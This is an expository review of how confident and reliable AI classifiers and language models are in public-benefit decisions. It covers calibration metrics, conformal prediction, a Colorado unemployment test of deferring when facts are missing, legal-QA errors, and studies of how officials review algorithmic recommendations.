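An agency might instead treat agreement between configurations as a sign of confidence. When Yorke kept only the 908 questions on which all eight configurations agreed, the default configuration's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, though no label changed. This is selective classification with 76% coverage. It is legitimate if a person decides the other 291 questions, but misleading if the agency leaves them out and reports 79.0% as its classifier's accuracy.

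Filtering removed an atypical set of cases, including half of the questions about public lands, a topic the model handled very badly. Of the 480 labels that the eight configurations gave to the 60 questions on that topic, 440 differed from the human coding. Agreement among the configurations on the remaining cases was also weak evidence of correctness, because all eight used the same model and could share its mistakes. On 191 of the 908 questions (21%), all eight agreed on a label that differed from the human coding.

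Official guidance gives agencies considerable freedom in how they report such results. Yorke examined 37 UK and EU documents on the use of AI in public services and found that both the UK and EU documents call for testing and human oversight but leave important choices about measures and pass marks to public bodies or their suppliers. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires suppliers of high-risk systems to define metrics and thresholds in advance but does not set the values. Some British guidance is more specific about stability, and a guide by several national audit offices recommends running the same prompt several times. None of the passages Yorke cites addresses the effect of dropping disputed cases.

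As an illustration, one British testing framework sets the pass mark at more than 80% of sampled outputs judged acceptable by reviewers. If matching the human label counted as acceptable, Yorke's default configuration would fail when measured on all its outputs (69.6%), narrowly fail on the undisputed ones (79.0%) and pass on those the score rule left unreviewed (83.6%). Yorke proposes that agencies keep a short record of the model version, the configuration, the excluded cases and the review rule, which would at least let an outsider tell these three figures apart. The document study covers what the texts require, not what agencies do. Yorke coded the documents with AI assistance and checked every entry, but reports no comparison with a second coder.

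### Models trained to give usable scores

Low-quality scores are avoidable. *Beveridge* (Jothi, 2026) presents a family of models that make narrow decisions about documents without generating text, such as whether an invoice exceeds a limit or which department should handle a complaint. The smaller model, Beveridge-Large-C, reads the document and the possible answers together and computes a probability for each answer. A conventional rule engine extracts amounts and dates and passes exact comparisons to the network. After training, Jothi applied temperature scaling, with a separate temperature for each type of question.

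Jothi measures the share of answers that can be automated at a target accuracy, which is a single point on the curve of error against coverage. The analyst automates answers from most to least confident for as long as at least 95% of the automated ones are right. Beveridge-Large-C could automate 76% of 10,238 answers at this target, and 93% at a target of 90%. At the 95% target, about 7,780 answers would go out automatically, about 390 of them wrong. Sorting by confidence would leave staff to review the remaining 2,460, of which about 940, or 38%, would be wrong.

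At a 95% accuracy target, none of the answers from five general language models could be automated. Jothi asked each model to state a probability for every option, with extended reasoning switched off or set low. Each model gave its maximum confidence to between 23% and 67% of its answers. No threshold can separate answers with identical scores, so an agency would have had to automate all of a model's maximum-confidence answers or none of them, and for every model fewer than 95% of those answers were correct. At a 90% target, two of the five models could have automated 74% and 71% of their answers, which suggests that the result at 95% partly reflects how coarse the stated scores were.

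The results need independent confirmation. Jothi developed the models and ran the tests, and 5,700 of the 10,238 answers came from a benchmark of documents that Jothi's own program had generated. The layouts and templates were new to the models, but artificial invoices are probably tidier than the papers a benefit claimant uploads. Jothi also used the test answers to find the cut-off for 95% accuracy. An agency has to set its threshold before it knows the answers, so accuracy on later cases may fall short of the target.

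Even on the generated documents, Beveridge-Large-C correctly identified how late an invoice had been paid 27.0% of the time, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 35.3%. The rule engine did not calculate dates relative to the present day, but a benefit agency would need that calculation to decide whether an appeal arrived in time.

The larger model, Beveridge-Pro-C, was overconfident on customer-support messages, which it was not trained on. It gave 98.8% of its answers a confidence of at least 0.8, and 88.3% of those answers were right. Jothi advises against using the models for legal advice or consequential decisions and recommends keeping a person involved.

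### Why a small gap matters more near certainty

Jothi's results also show a weakness of the expected calibration error (ECE), which was better for the model that would have let through far more errors. The smaller model, tested on a public set of 2,000 questions, was underconfident. Only 14.0% of its answers had a confidence of 0.8 or more, and 97.1% of those were right. With a threshold of 0.8, an agency would automate about 280 answers, of which about eight would be wrong. The larger model, tested on 500 support messages, was overconfident. At the same threshold, the agency would automate 494 answers, of which about 58 would be wrong. Yet the larger model had an ECE of 0.105, which is better than the smaller model's 0.170 because a lower ECE means better calibration.

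Besides ignoring the direction of a gap, the ECE counts it equally wherever on the scale it occurs. At a confidence of 0.60, one extra percentage point of error raises the errors from 40 to 41 in every 100 cases. At 0.99, it raises them from one to two. Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, therefore argue that analysts should judge a gap relative to $1-c$, the error rate that a confidence of $c$ implies. They propose the calibrated size ratio:

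$$\text{CSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,:\,\text{wrong}} \frac{1}{1-c_i}$$

Each error counts for more the more confident the system was. An error at 0.70 adds 3.3 to the sum, one at 0.95 adds 20 and one at 0.99 adds 100. The expected ratio is 1 for a calibrated system, and a higher value indicates overconfidence. In the earlier example, the 80 errors at 0.95 and the 50 errors at 0.70 give

$$\text{CSR} = \frac{80 \times 20 + 50 \times 3.33}{1{,}000} \approx 1.77$$

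A calibrated system would need about 1,770 cases to produce errors like those found in 1,000, a ratio of 1.77. Under perfect calibration, the ratio would average 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.13, so the observed ratio is about six standard deviations too high. If both gaps were reversed, with no errors in the upper band and 70 in the lower, the expected calibration error (ECE) would still be 0.05, but the ratio would fall to 0.23.

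The same sensitivity makes the ratio easy to distort. One error at a confidence of 0.9999 adds 10 to the ratio in a test of 1,000 cases, and the apparent error may come from a wrong reference label, like the human codes that Yorke's configurations unanimously contradicted. The formula also divides by zero when confidence is exactly 1. An agency could treat a high ratio as a reason to read the confidently wrong cases.

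Errors are also hard to count among decisions the system is nearly certain about. Suppose an agency expects 1% of its automatic decisions to be wrong and the true rate is 2%. If it checks a random sample of 100, it has a 13% chance of finding no errors. It would need to check about 300 and find no errors to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 1%.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

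Conformal prediction is a statistical method that deals with part of this problem. It returns a set of possible answers that contains the true answer with a probability the agency chooses in advance. The agency could decide a case automatically when the set contains a single answer and refer the case to an official when it contains more.

In the housing example, suppose the agency wants sets that contain the true answer 95% of the time and has 999 past cases that have reference labels and were not used to train the classifier. For each case, it computes 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the reference label. It sorts these values from smallest to largest and takes the 950th. If that value is 0.80, the set for a new case includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.20. If the classifier gives a new case probabilities of 0.95 for "one household" and 0.05 for "two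 households", the set contains only "one household" and the decision goes out automatically. If the probabilities are 0.70 and 0.30, the set contains both answers and an official decides.

The reasoning behind the guarantee is short. If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, its value is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so there is at least a 95% chance that it is among the lowest 950. In symbols, for a set $S$ and an allowed error rate $\alpha$,

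$$P(\text{true answer} \in S) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

This holds however badly calibrated the classifier is. A poor classifier produces more sets with two answers, which means more work for staff.

The 95% applies to all cases together, so the error rate among automatic decisions can be higher than 5%. Suppose that, of 1,000 new cases, 600 get a single answer and are decided automatically, and 400 get both answers. A set that contains both answers cannot be wrong, so all 50 permitted errors could fall among the 600 automatic decisions, an error rate of 8.3%. The errors could also be concentrated among claimants with irregular earnings. An agency can repeat the procedure separately for such a group if it has enough labelled cases, and some variants of the method limit errors among the automated cases alone.

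All of these versions assume exchangeability, meaning that the old and new cases could be shuffled together without changing the statistics. Amending a statute breaks this assumption, just as it upsets calibration. The guarantee also applies only to agreement with the reference labels, so it offers no protection if the officials who supplied those labels followed a faulty manual.

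## Language models deciding unemployment claims with missing facts

A model calculates its confidence from the contents of the file, so a high score does not mean the file contains enough for a lawful decision. Unemployment claims are a good test of this because their files are often incomplete. American states pay unemployment insurance to people who lost their jobs through no fault of their own, and an official called an adjudicator must determine why each job ended. Workers may not know which facts matter, and employers may allege misconduct without giving details. Zeichner, Perez and colleagues explain for the US Department of Labor that adjudicators often need more information before they can decide, so they interview claimants and employers or send them written questions.

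*Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models withhold a decision when a claim lacks a necessary fact. The Colorado Department of Labor and Employment gave the Stanford University researchers access to its training materials and its guide for adjudicators, which the public cannot see.

### Why sufficient facts come before confidence

In one of the study's examples, a worker resigned on 15 May, within a week of the employer cutting the hourly rate from $35 to $25. The employer said the cut was permanent and due to budget constraints. The usual local rate for the job was $32 to $38. A worker who resigns over a pay cut can get benefits only if the cut was unreasonable and the worker both objected to it and did not accept the new terms. The file does not show whether this worker objected.

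Suppose that the cut was clearly unreasonable and that 95% of workers who resign within a week of such a cut objected first. Those who objected qualify and the others do not, so a perfectly calibrated model would calculate

$$P(\text{eligible} \mid \text{file}) = 1 \times 0.95 + 0 \times 0.05 = 0.95$$

With a threshold of 0.90, the agency would approve all such claims automatically. One approval in 20 would be wrong, although asking each worker one question could have prevented the error. Another claim might also score 0.95 with every relevant fact on file, because one adjudicator in 20 would consider that particular cut reasonable. That claim requires someone's judgement, and calling the worker for more facts would not help.

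Afane and colleagues place their question "upstream" of calibration because they ask whether the information permits an answer at all. In selective classification, an agency chooses how often to defer, but an adjudicator who lacks a required fact has a legal duty to defer. A decision made without that fact is defective even if it turns out to be right, as with MiDAS's fraud findings in Michigan.

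The legal expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s handled missing facts more safely than language models do. Their programmers turned each statutory requirement into a step in a decision tree, and the program stopped if it lacked the fact for that step. But experts had to translate the law provision by provision, and the programs could not adapt when a statute changed. Language models can apply written guidance without this work, but they have no built-in rule that stops them when a fact is missing.

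### The Colorado test

The researchers prepared 250 questions on Colorado unemployment law, covering resignations, dismissals for misconduct, availability for work and similar issues. They withheld one to four necessary facts from 139 of the questions (56%), so the right answer to those was "inconclusive". The other 111 contained enough information for a definite answer. One case involved five statutory requirements and concerned a worker dismissed over the use of a non-prescribed controlled substance at work. The models reached the right decision when given facts on all five requirements, but standard models still gave a definite answer when the researchers withheld one.

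The study compared Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT 5.2, and Google's Gemini 3 and NotebookLM, a tool for asking questions about uploaded documents. All four received the same statutes, regulations and official guidance through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. Lack of access to the law therefore can't explain why the systems did so much worse on incomplete cases.

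In the standard prompt, the researchers asked for a "clear determination and reasoning in one paragraph". They then gave three of the systems a stricter prompt, with instructions to answer "inconclusive" when critical information was missing, name the missing facts, and check each statutory requirement, deadline and threshold. They also told these models to assume that claimants were available for work and had earned enough to qualify, unless the question stated otherwise. Without these assumptions, a model could have called almost any case incomplete.

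| System | Complete cases, standard prompt | Incomplete cases, standard prompt | Complete cases, strict prompt | Incomplete cases, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% | 90% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% | 88% | 65% |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 30% | 68% | 90% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% | – | – |

With the standard prompt, the systems correctly withheld a decision in an average of only 15% of incomplete cases, although every system did well on complete cases. A test that used only complete files, as most legal benchmarks do, would not have revealed this problem.

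GPT 5.2 deferred in 70% of cases with four missing facts, but in fewer than 35% of most other incomplete cases. Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM deferred in only 7% of cases with one missing fact. Those cases are the hardest to recognise as incomplete because they look most like complete ones.

Sonnet 4.5 denied benefits in 94 of the 139 incomplete cases (68%), even though none of them contained a disqualifying fact. The model may have treated requirements that nobody had mentioned as ones the claimant had failed, but the results do not establish the cause. A wrongful denial leaves an unemployed person without income. A premature approval can also do harm, because the agency may later demand the money back.

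The standard prompt probably contributed to these results, since it asked for a clear determination and did not mention that the model could withhold one. The stricter prompt reduced GPT 5.2's premature decisions on incomplete cases from about 97 to 14, but the model's errors on complete cases rose from about 17 to 36. When a system sends back a complete claim, the claimant waits for money that the agency could already have granted. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026), a study of the same Colorado department, reports that fact-finding can take weeks.

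More elaborate reasoning did not remove this trade-off. The researchers combined the strict prompt with five established techniques, including step-by-step reasoning and a debate between several copies of the model. GPT 5.2 then got 76–87% of complete cases right, but its correct deferral rate fell from 90% to 49–64%. When the researchers added instructions to look for gaps, correct deferral rose to 84–96%, but accuracy on complete cases dropped to 50–74%. The prompts mostly changed how cautious the model was across all cases, with limited improvement in telling complete files from incomplete ones.

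### SPEC applied to the pay cut

Afane and colleagues developed Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists (SPEC), a method that separates the search for missing facts from the decision. It first retrieves the relevant passages of law and guidance word for word. Three agents then work in sequence, each a separate use of the language model with its own instructions. The first lists the legal requirements and considerations without assessing the claim. The second quotes a stated fact that satisfies each item or marks the item as unaddressed. The third reviews both lists and can overturn the second agent's findings. SPEC issues a decision only if no critical information is missing. Otherwise it returns "inconclusive" and names the missing information.

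For the pay cut, the first two steps should produce something like this:

| Requirement or consideration | Relevant facts in the file | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The cut was unreasonable | Pay fell by $10 an hour, to $7 below the bottom of the local range | Depends on the next four rows |
| Whether the employer cut other workers' pay too | None | Unaddressed |
| Whether similar workers accepted the cut | None | Unaddressed |
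| The employer's finances | "Budget constraints" | Partly addressed |
| Economic conditions | Local pay range only | Partly addressed |
| The worker objected and did not accept the new terms | Resignation within a week | Objection unaddressed |

The third agent may accept reasonable inferences. A resignation within a week suggests that the worker did not accept the lower rate, but the worker could have left without objecting to the employer. If the facts omit a factor that the law requires an adjudicator to consider, the agent must also treat that as a gap. Under these rules the method should defer and ask whether and how the worker objected, whether the cut applied to everyone in the same job, and whether colleagues accepted it. The answers could change the result, because a permanent cut of 29% for one person is easier to call unreasonable than the same cut for a whole workforce that agreed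 to it to keep a struggling firm open.

Other rules limit excessive caution. SPEC accepts a stated fact unless another statement contradicts it, so the employer need not prove the budget constraints at this stage. Missing information counts as a gap only if it applies to the case. For example, overtime pay is irrelevant to a cut in the basic rate.

In the paper's notation, $R$ is the set of legal requirements, $F$ the facts in the question, and $G$ the information gap:

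$$G = \{r \in R : r \text{ is not satisfied by } F\}$$

The system should decide only when $G$ is empty. Read literally, the definition of $G$ is too broad, because it includes requirements that the facts contradict. If the file recorded that the worker had willingly accepted $25 an hour, the requirement to object would not be met, but the adjudicator could refuse the claim without further questions. The second agent's instructions are closer to what an agency needs, because they define a gap as a requirement that the file does not address or addresses incompletely.

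### How well SPEC worked

SPEC decided 89% of complete cases correctly and correctly deferred 89% of incomplete ones. It ran on Sonnet 4.5, so the fairest comparison is with the same model under the strict prompt, which decided 90% of complete cases correctly and deferred 44% of incomplete ones. SPEC still decided about 15 incomplete cases too early and got about 12 complete ones wrong.

The researchers also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. With all three agents merged into one, SPEC scored 83% on complete cases and 75% on incomplete ones. Merging only the second and third agents gave 85% and 70%, and the researchers concluded that the separate reviewer contributed most. The evidence for that ranking is weak, because merging two agents should not do more damage than merging all three, and the five-point gap on incomplete cases amounts to only about seven cases. The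 results better support the broader finding that three separate steps work better than one or two. Using fixed prompts instead of instructions written for each question did less harm, with scores of 86% and 83%.

Results also varied with the underlying model. SPEC decided more readily on Gemini 3 and deferred more readily on GPT 5.2. An agency that changed the model would need to test the procedure again.

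The incomplete cases were tidier than real files because the researchers made them by removing facts from complete ones. A real employer may describe an incident vaguely or contradict the worker about it. SPEC treats a conflict over a decisive fact as a gap, which is right at first, but some conflicts remain after everyone has answered, and some employers never reply. The adjudicator must then decide on the available evidence, a stage the test did not cover. The test also checked whether a system answered "inconclusive" but not whether it named the right missing fact, although a deferral does little for a claimant who then has to answer the wrong question.

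The study covered one state, and no adjudicators used the system. Other researchers can use the published questions, but the method depends on the department's guide, which they cannot use. The lack of access is a serious limitation for claimants too, because parts of the test for an unreasonable pay cut may appear only in guidance they cannot read.

Afane and colleagues expect SPEC's advantage to be larger in practice, because the adjudicators in Magesh and colleagues' study asked for more facts in 87% of claims. They are right about its advantage over systems that rarely defer. But if 87% of claims were incomplete, GPT 5.2 with the strict prompt would get 0.87 × 90% + 0.13 × 68%, or about 87%, of all cases right, and SPEC's lead over it would shrink from nine percentage points to two. A program that answered "inconclusive" to everything would also score 87%, so an agency should look at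 accuracy on complete and incomplete claims separately. The 87% rate of requests for more facts comes from a sample of resignations, and undisputed layoffs need much less investigation.

### Confident errors in Indian contract law

A model can also be wrong about the law when the file contains every fact it needs. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) put 60 questions on Indian contract law to ChatGPT running GPT-5.2, to Meta AI through WhatsApp, and to Perplexity, which searches the web before it answers. They took most of the scenarios from decided cases and removed names, dates and places so that the systems could not look them up. They prompted each system to act as a senior jurist and give a definitive verdict, the statutory authority for it and a confidence score from 1 to 10.

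Their main measure is the high-confidence error rate, the share of all questions that a system answered wrongly with a confidence of 9 or 10.

| | ChatGPT | Perplexity | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 60 | 53 (88%) | 46 (77%) | 41 (68%) |
| Average stated confidence | 9.4 | 8.8 | 9.1 |
| Wrong answers | 7 | 14 | 19 |
| Wrong answers with confidence of 9 or 10 | 4 | 9 | 19 |
| High-confidence error rate | 6.7% | 15.0% | 31.7% |

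Meta AI was right far less often than ChatGPT, but its average confidence was only slightly lower. A lawyer who checked only the answers with confidence below 9 would have found three of ChatGPT's seven errors and none of Meta AI's 19.

The high-confidence error rate depends on both how often a system is wrong and how often it states high confidence. A system that always stated a confidence of 8 would have a rate of zero even if half its answers were wrong, while one that always stated 10 and was right 95% of the time would have a rate of 5%. The error rate among confident answers is more useful for setting a threshold, but calculating it also requires the number of confident answers that were right, so the published figures give only a minimum. Even if all 41 of Meta AI's correct answers had a confidence of 9 or 10, 19 of its 60 confident answers (32%) would have been wrong. ChatGPT's minimum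 is 4 of 57 (7%), which would be consistent with reading a 9 as a 90% chance of being right.

Ten of the questions mainly concerned a 2018 change in the law on specific performance, an order to carry out a contract instead of paying damages. Courts previously had discretion over such orders, but the amendment made them the normal remedy, with exceptions. ChatGPT got seven of these questions right, Perplexity six and Meta AI five. Perplexity gave a nonexistent seven-day period where the statute requires at least 30 days' written notice. Such errors matter for benefits too, because legislatures often amend the rules.

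John and colleagues suggest that the models favour older judgments over the newer statute because the judgments are far more numerous. They acknowledge that they could not observe this inside the models, and the scores are weak evidence for it. Each system got only one more answer right in the preceding group of ten questions, on damages and contract terms, than in the 2018 group, where at least one question was a control that did not depend on the amendment.

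The demand for a definitive verdict is another problem because the correct answer to one question was that the law remained unsettled, so a system had to disregard the prompt to get it right. John and colleagues accept that the prompt may have raised the stated confidence, and they do not present the error rate as an estimate of calibration. They report no repeat runs or second grader, although Yorke's experiment with parliamentary questions suggests that some answers would change on a second run. With only 60 questions, the large difference between ChatGPT and Meta AI is more reliable than the exact percentages.

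### Newer models and use by state agencies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released newer models since the Colorado test, so an agency might no longer choose the ones it scored. More capable models are not necessarily better at deferring. Afane and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark of unanswerable questions on which larger models did no better than smaller ones, and training models to reason made them worse at declining to answer. That benchmark also predates the current models. The Colorado test's questions and evaluation framework are public, so an agency can test a new model the same way before adopting it, using its own guidance in place of Colorado's.

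Colorado's own tool leaves the decision to adjudicators. It suggests topics that need follow-up and drafts questions for the worker or employer. Magesh and colleagues developed it with the department and tested it on past claims in a randomised trial. Eight adjudicators worked on resignation cases with the tool in some weeks and without it in others, producing 788 results. Members of the department's quality team then compared the results without knowing which had involved the tool.

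The tool saved an average of four seconds per claim, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adjudicators who used it asked an average of 4.3 questions, compared with 3.8 without it, but the reviewers found no overall improvement in quality. In 54% of 90 comparisons, the reviewers preferred the tool's unedited drafts to the questionnaires the department had originally sent, and in 31% they preferred the originals. But they also preferred the questionnaires that the trial's adjudicators wrote without the tool to the originals, by 56% to 26%. The adjudicators may have been unusually skilled, or may have taken more care because they had no backlog and knew others would examine their work.

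The two adjudicators who said the tool often helped them find new topics did write better questionnaires with it, so it may be most useful to staff who tend to miss things. The trial measured the quality of the questions, not whether the final decisions were right. Stanford Law School's *Stanford RegLab and Colorado Labor Department Receive Award for AI Adjudication Tool* reports that the project later won an award as a pilot. Arnold Ventures, one of the project's funders, still says in *Colorado Puts AI to the Test for Unemployment Claims* that the tool "speeds up unemployment decisions", a claim the trial does not support.

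Utah also uses a language model, Google's Gemini, to collect facts from claimants and prepare summaries and timelines for adjudicators. Novatio Solutions' *Novatio Deploys AI-Powered Adjudication Assistant to Help Utah Modernize Unemployment Claims Processing* (2026), a press release from the supplier, reports that the project went from concept to live use in nine weeks, but gives no accuracy figures. A state official hoped the system would reduce follow-up calls, which would be an improvement only if the first conversation had already produced the necessary facts.

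In Ohio, adjudicators use generative AI to search a 470-page policy manual and the state's laws, and officials report that it has cut research time (StateTech's *Ohio Uses Generative AI to Simplify Unemployment Policies, Improve Call Reviews* (2026)). Los Angeles has stronger evidence for a similar use in other benefit programmes. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* summarises a randomised trial and a 14-week pilot of a chatbot for caseworkers there. The chatbot improved caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40%, with the largest gains in difficult cases, but usage tended to decline over time. Both tools help staff find the right rule, which is a different problem from recognising a missing fact.

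Nevada has gone furthest towards having a model propose the decision itself. A Google system compares the transcript of an unemployment appeal hearing with earlier cases and the law, then recommends a ruling. An official called an appeals referee must check it before issuing the final decision. In Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), the employment department's chief information officer, Carl Stanfield, described the system as already in use and said it had cut hours of work to five minutes. But The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported that the department was still rolling it out in March 2026, after unsatisfactory accuracy had delayed the project. Stanfield may have been describing test results.

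Stanfield gave no accuracy figure. He argued that referees can check a recommendation quickly because they attended the hearing and know what to look for. He said the system produces a recommendation in two minutes and the referee spends another three to five minutes checking it, after a hearing that lasts up to five hours.

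## How officials respond to wrong recommendations

A Nevada appeals referee who spends three to five minutes checking a recommended ruling may correct a mistake, miss it, or replace a right answer with a wrong one. The value of this check depends on how often officials accept right recommendations and how often they catch wrong ones. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of New York's court rules on AI, uses these two rates to measure whether people rely on a tool appropriately.

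### What a review adds

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. A reviewer catches 20% of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects 2% of the 900 correct ones. The reviewer therefore corrects 20 errors, leaves 80 in place and adds 18 new ones. Paying someone to review all 1,000 files reduces the number of errors only from 100 to 98.

Let $e$ be the share of recommendations that are wrong, $c$ the share of those that the reviewer catches, and $r$ the share of right recommendations that the reviewer rejects. If every caught error leads to the right decision, the error rate after review is

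$$e(1-c) + (1-e)\,r$$

Review lowers the error rate only if $ec$ is greater than $(1-e)r$. When one recommendation in ten is wrong, $c$ must be more than nine times $r$. For the reviewer in the example, $c$ is ten times $r$, just above this threshold.

The condition is harder to meet when the system is more accurate. If only 20 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong and the reviewer behaves as before, the reviewer catches four errors but rejects about 20 correct recommendations, which raises the total number of errors from 20 to about 36. This count treats all errors alike, but an agency may reasonably accept some needless rejections if each one only delays a payment while each error caught would have left someone without income.

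How often officials catch errors also depends on whether the errors are visible. Williams points out that a lawyer can look up a fabricated citation, but nothing in a draft shows that the program left out a precedent. The lawyer can find the omission only by repeating the research. In the housing case, a summary of the file might omit that the brother and sister keep separate accounts, and an official who read only the summary could not catch the error.

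New York's rules rely on careful review. According to Williams, existing studies of legal AI measure how often tools fail but not how easily people detect the failures. Without that evidence, courts and bar associations use training, checklists and duties to review, none of which measures what share of errors a reviewer catches.

### Wrong risk scores in Allegheny County

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided rare evidence from real casework. In August 2016 the county began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The tool estimates how likely a child is to be removed from home and how likely the hotline is to receive another report about the child. It converts these estimates into scores from 1 to 20 and displays the highest score in the family. If the removal score is 18 or more,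 the screen also shows a "mandatory screen-in" label, but staff can still decline to investigate if a supervisor agrees.

Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool calculated some scores from incorrect histories. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores from corrected data and compared them with the ones staff had seen. They examined 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, before and after the tool's introduction. They excluded reports that had no displayed score, that the law required staff to investigate, or that were linked to open investigations.

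| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All reports, before and after the tool's introduction | about 45% |
| Corrected score in the "mandatory" range, before the tool | 58% |
| Corrected score in the "mandatory" range, after | 71% |
| Labelled "mandatory" on screen | 66% |
| Wrongly labelled "mandatory" on screen | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, too low | almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct or too high | around 30% |

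Staff did not simply follow the displayed score. When it was between 11 and 15, they were about twice as likely to investigate a report if the score understated its risk. These decisions seem to have been sound. Among the reports staff investigated in that range, the county opened a case for services in more than half of those with understated risk, compared with 15% of the rest.

Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the reports that wrongly carried the "mandatory" label, and below the top of the scale De-Arteaga and colleagues saw no clear tendency to discount overstated scores. Some of those investigations may have been justified by what the caller described, even if the corrected score was moderate, because that score is also only a prediction. The other 43% is therefore not a measure of how often staff caught the error.

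The results also do not show that staff noticed the fault. The records contained the correct history, so an employee who ignored the score and read them would also have made decisions closer to the corrected score. Staff changed which reports they investigated after August 2016, so they probably gave the tool some weight. But among reports with a corrected score in the "mandatory" range, they investigated about the same share whatever score the screen displayed. This finding may be imprecise because large errors in the score were rare. If the displayed score made no difference to these reports, it is unclear why the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

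The working conditions were unusually good for catching errors. Staff heard the call themselves, could open the administrative records, which included family, criminal and child-welfare history, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these conditions probably helped staff catch errors, but a retrospective study cannot separate the effect of each. They also ask whether staff hired after the tool arrived would do as well.

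The tool did not show an explanation or the data behind its score. If it had listed a family as having no previous reports, staff might have spotted the fault, but they might also have trusted the list and stopped opening the original records.

How officials respond may also depend on the type of decision. As De-Arteaga and colleagues note, much of the research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, such as identifying a fault in an aircraft, where the truth already exists. Research on forecasts of human behaviour has more often found the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a program's advice after seeing it make mistakes. The Allegheny tool makes forecasts, but most benefit decisions concern existing facts, such as who lives in a household, so officials who make them could be more inclined to defer to the program.

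### The Dutch teacher experiments

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) tested whether people defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert. Participants in the Netherlands imagined sitting on a school board and having to choose which of three new teachers would lose her job. For each teacher, they saw a personnel officer's written assessment and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her future performance. Half the participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and the other half read that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate.

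The scores and written assessments always conflicted. The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, had a positive or mixed written assessment, while a colleague with a higher score had the negative one. Dismissing the teacher with the 4 counted as following the score.

The first two experiments used members of the public, who can serve on Dutch school boards, and the third used civil servants. The second and third also tested selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. For some participants, the researchers gave the lowest-scoring teacher a Moroccan surname, El Amrani, instead of a typical Dutch one. The comparison of surnames includes only participants of Dutch descent.

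| Experiment | Participants | Followed algorithm's score | Followed consultants' score | Followed score, Moroccan surname | Followed score, Dutch surname |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 605 | 11.5% | 11.9% | – | – |
| March 2020 | 904 | 10.8% | 9.5% | 12.3% | 8.6% |
| February 2021, civil servants | 1,345 | 4.8% | 8.6% | 5.0% | 8.3% |

In the first two experiments, the source of the score made no significant difference. In the third, the civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the algorithm than to follow the consultants. None of the three experiments therefore found automation bias as Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested it, meaning a greater readiness to follow an algorithm than to follow a person.

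The evidence of selective adherence in the second experiment is fairly weak. The difference between 12.3% and 8.6% is significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.042), although the researchers had registered their prediction in advance. It was no longer significant when they excluded participants who had misread the task. Using an algorithm also did not appear to make the bias worse, as the gap between the surnames was larger when the scores came from consultants.

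Civil servants, by contrast, were less likely to dismiss the teacher with the Moroccan surname. They took part weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. The tax authority had selected benefit claims for scrutiny with a learning algorithm that used nationality as a factor. Employees checked the selected claims by hand, but this did not remove the bias. The Dutch data protection authority found discrimination in both the automated selection and the officials' own investigations.

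Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made the civil servants more alert to discrimination and to faulty algorithms. When asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm, a third of them mentioned the scandal. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the difference between the algorithm and the consultants was no longer significant (6.9% against 8.8%). But some civil servants may have hidden their prejudices, because a panel with links to the government had invited them.

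### Why equal trust is not good judgement

People can treat algorithms and experts alike and still follow both too often. The comparison would have shown no automation bias even if 80% of participants had followed a bad score from either source. Participants followed the score about one time in ten, but this does not mean they recognised wrong advice, because nobody knew which invented teacher would perform worst. If the score really was 95% accurate, many of the people who rejected it made a mistake.

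The experiments also had no cases in which the score and the written assessment agreed, so they do not measure how often people accept right advice or catch wrong advice.

Participants could easily see the conflict because the favourable assessment was in the same table as the low score. An official in a benefit office may have to open an attachment to find contrary evidence, and failing to look for it is a form of automation bias. Participants also made only one decision, while an official may see hundreds of accurate recommendations before a wrong one. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that deference could grow with repeated use of reliable systems.

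Magesh and colleagues' trial did involve working unemployment adjudicators, but it did not measure how often they rejected wrong recommendations.

### Confidence labels

A displayed confidence score could help if it drew officials' attention to the recommendations most likely to be wrong. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested this in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* with 184 members of the public and 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI system's answer, labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own answer. The system was right on ten of the puzzles. In an earlier pilot, people working alone were right about 26% of the time.

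The confidence label was helpful on eight puzzles, where it showed high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. Participants' accuracy on these puzzles rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice. On seven others the label was misleading, and accuracy rose by only two points. The remaining five had a medium confidence label.

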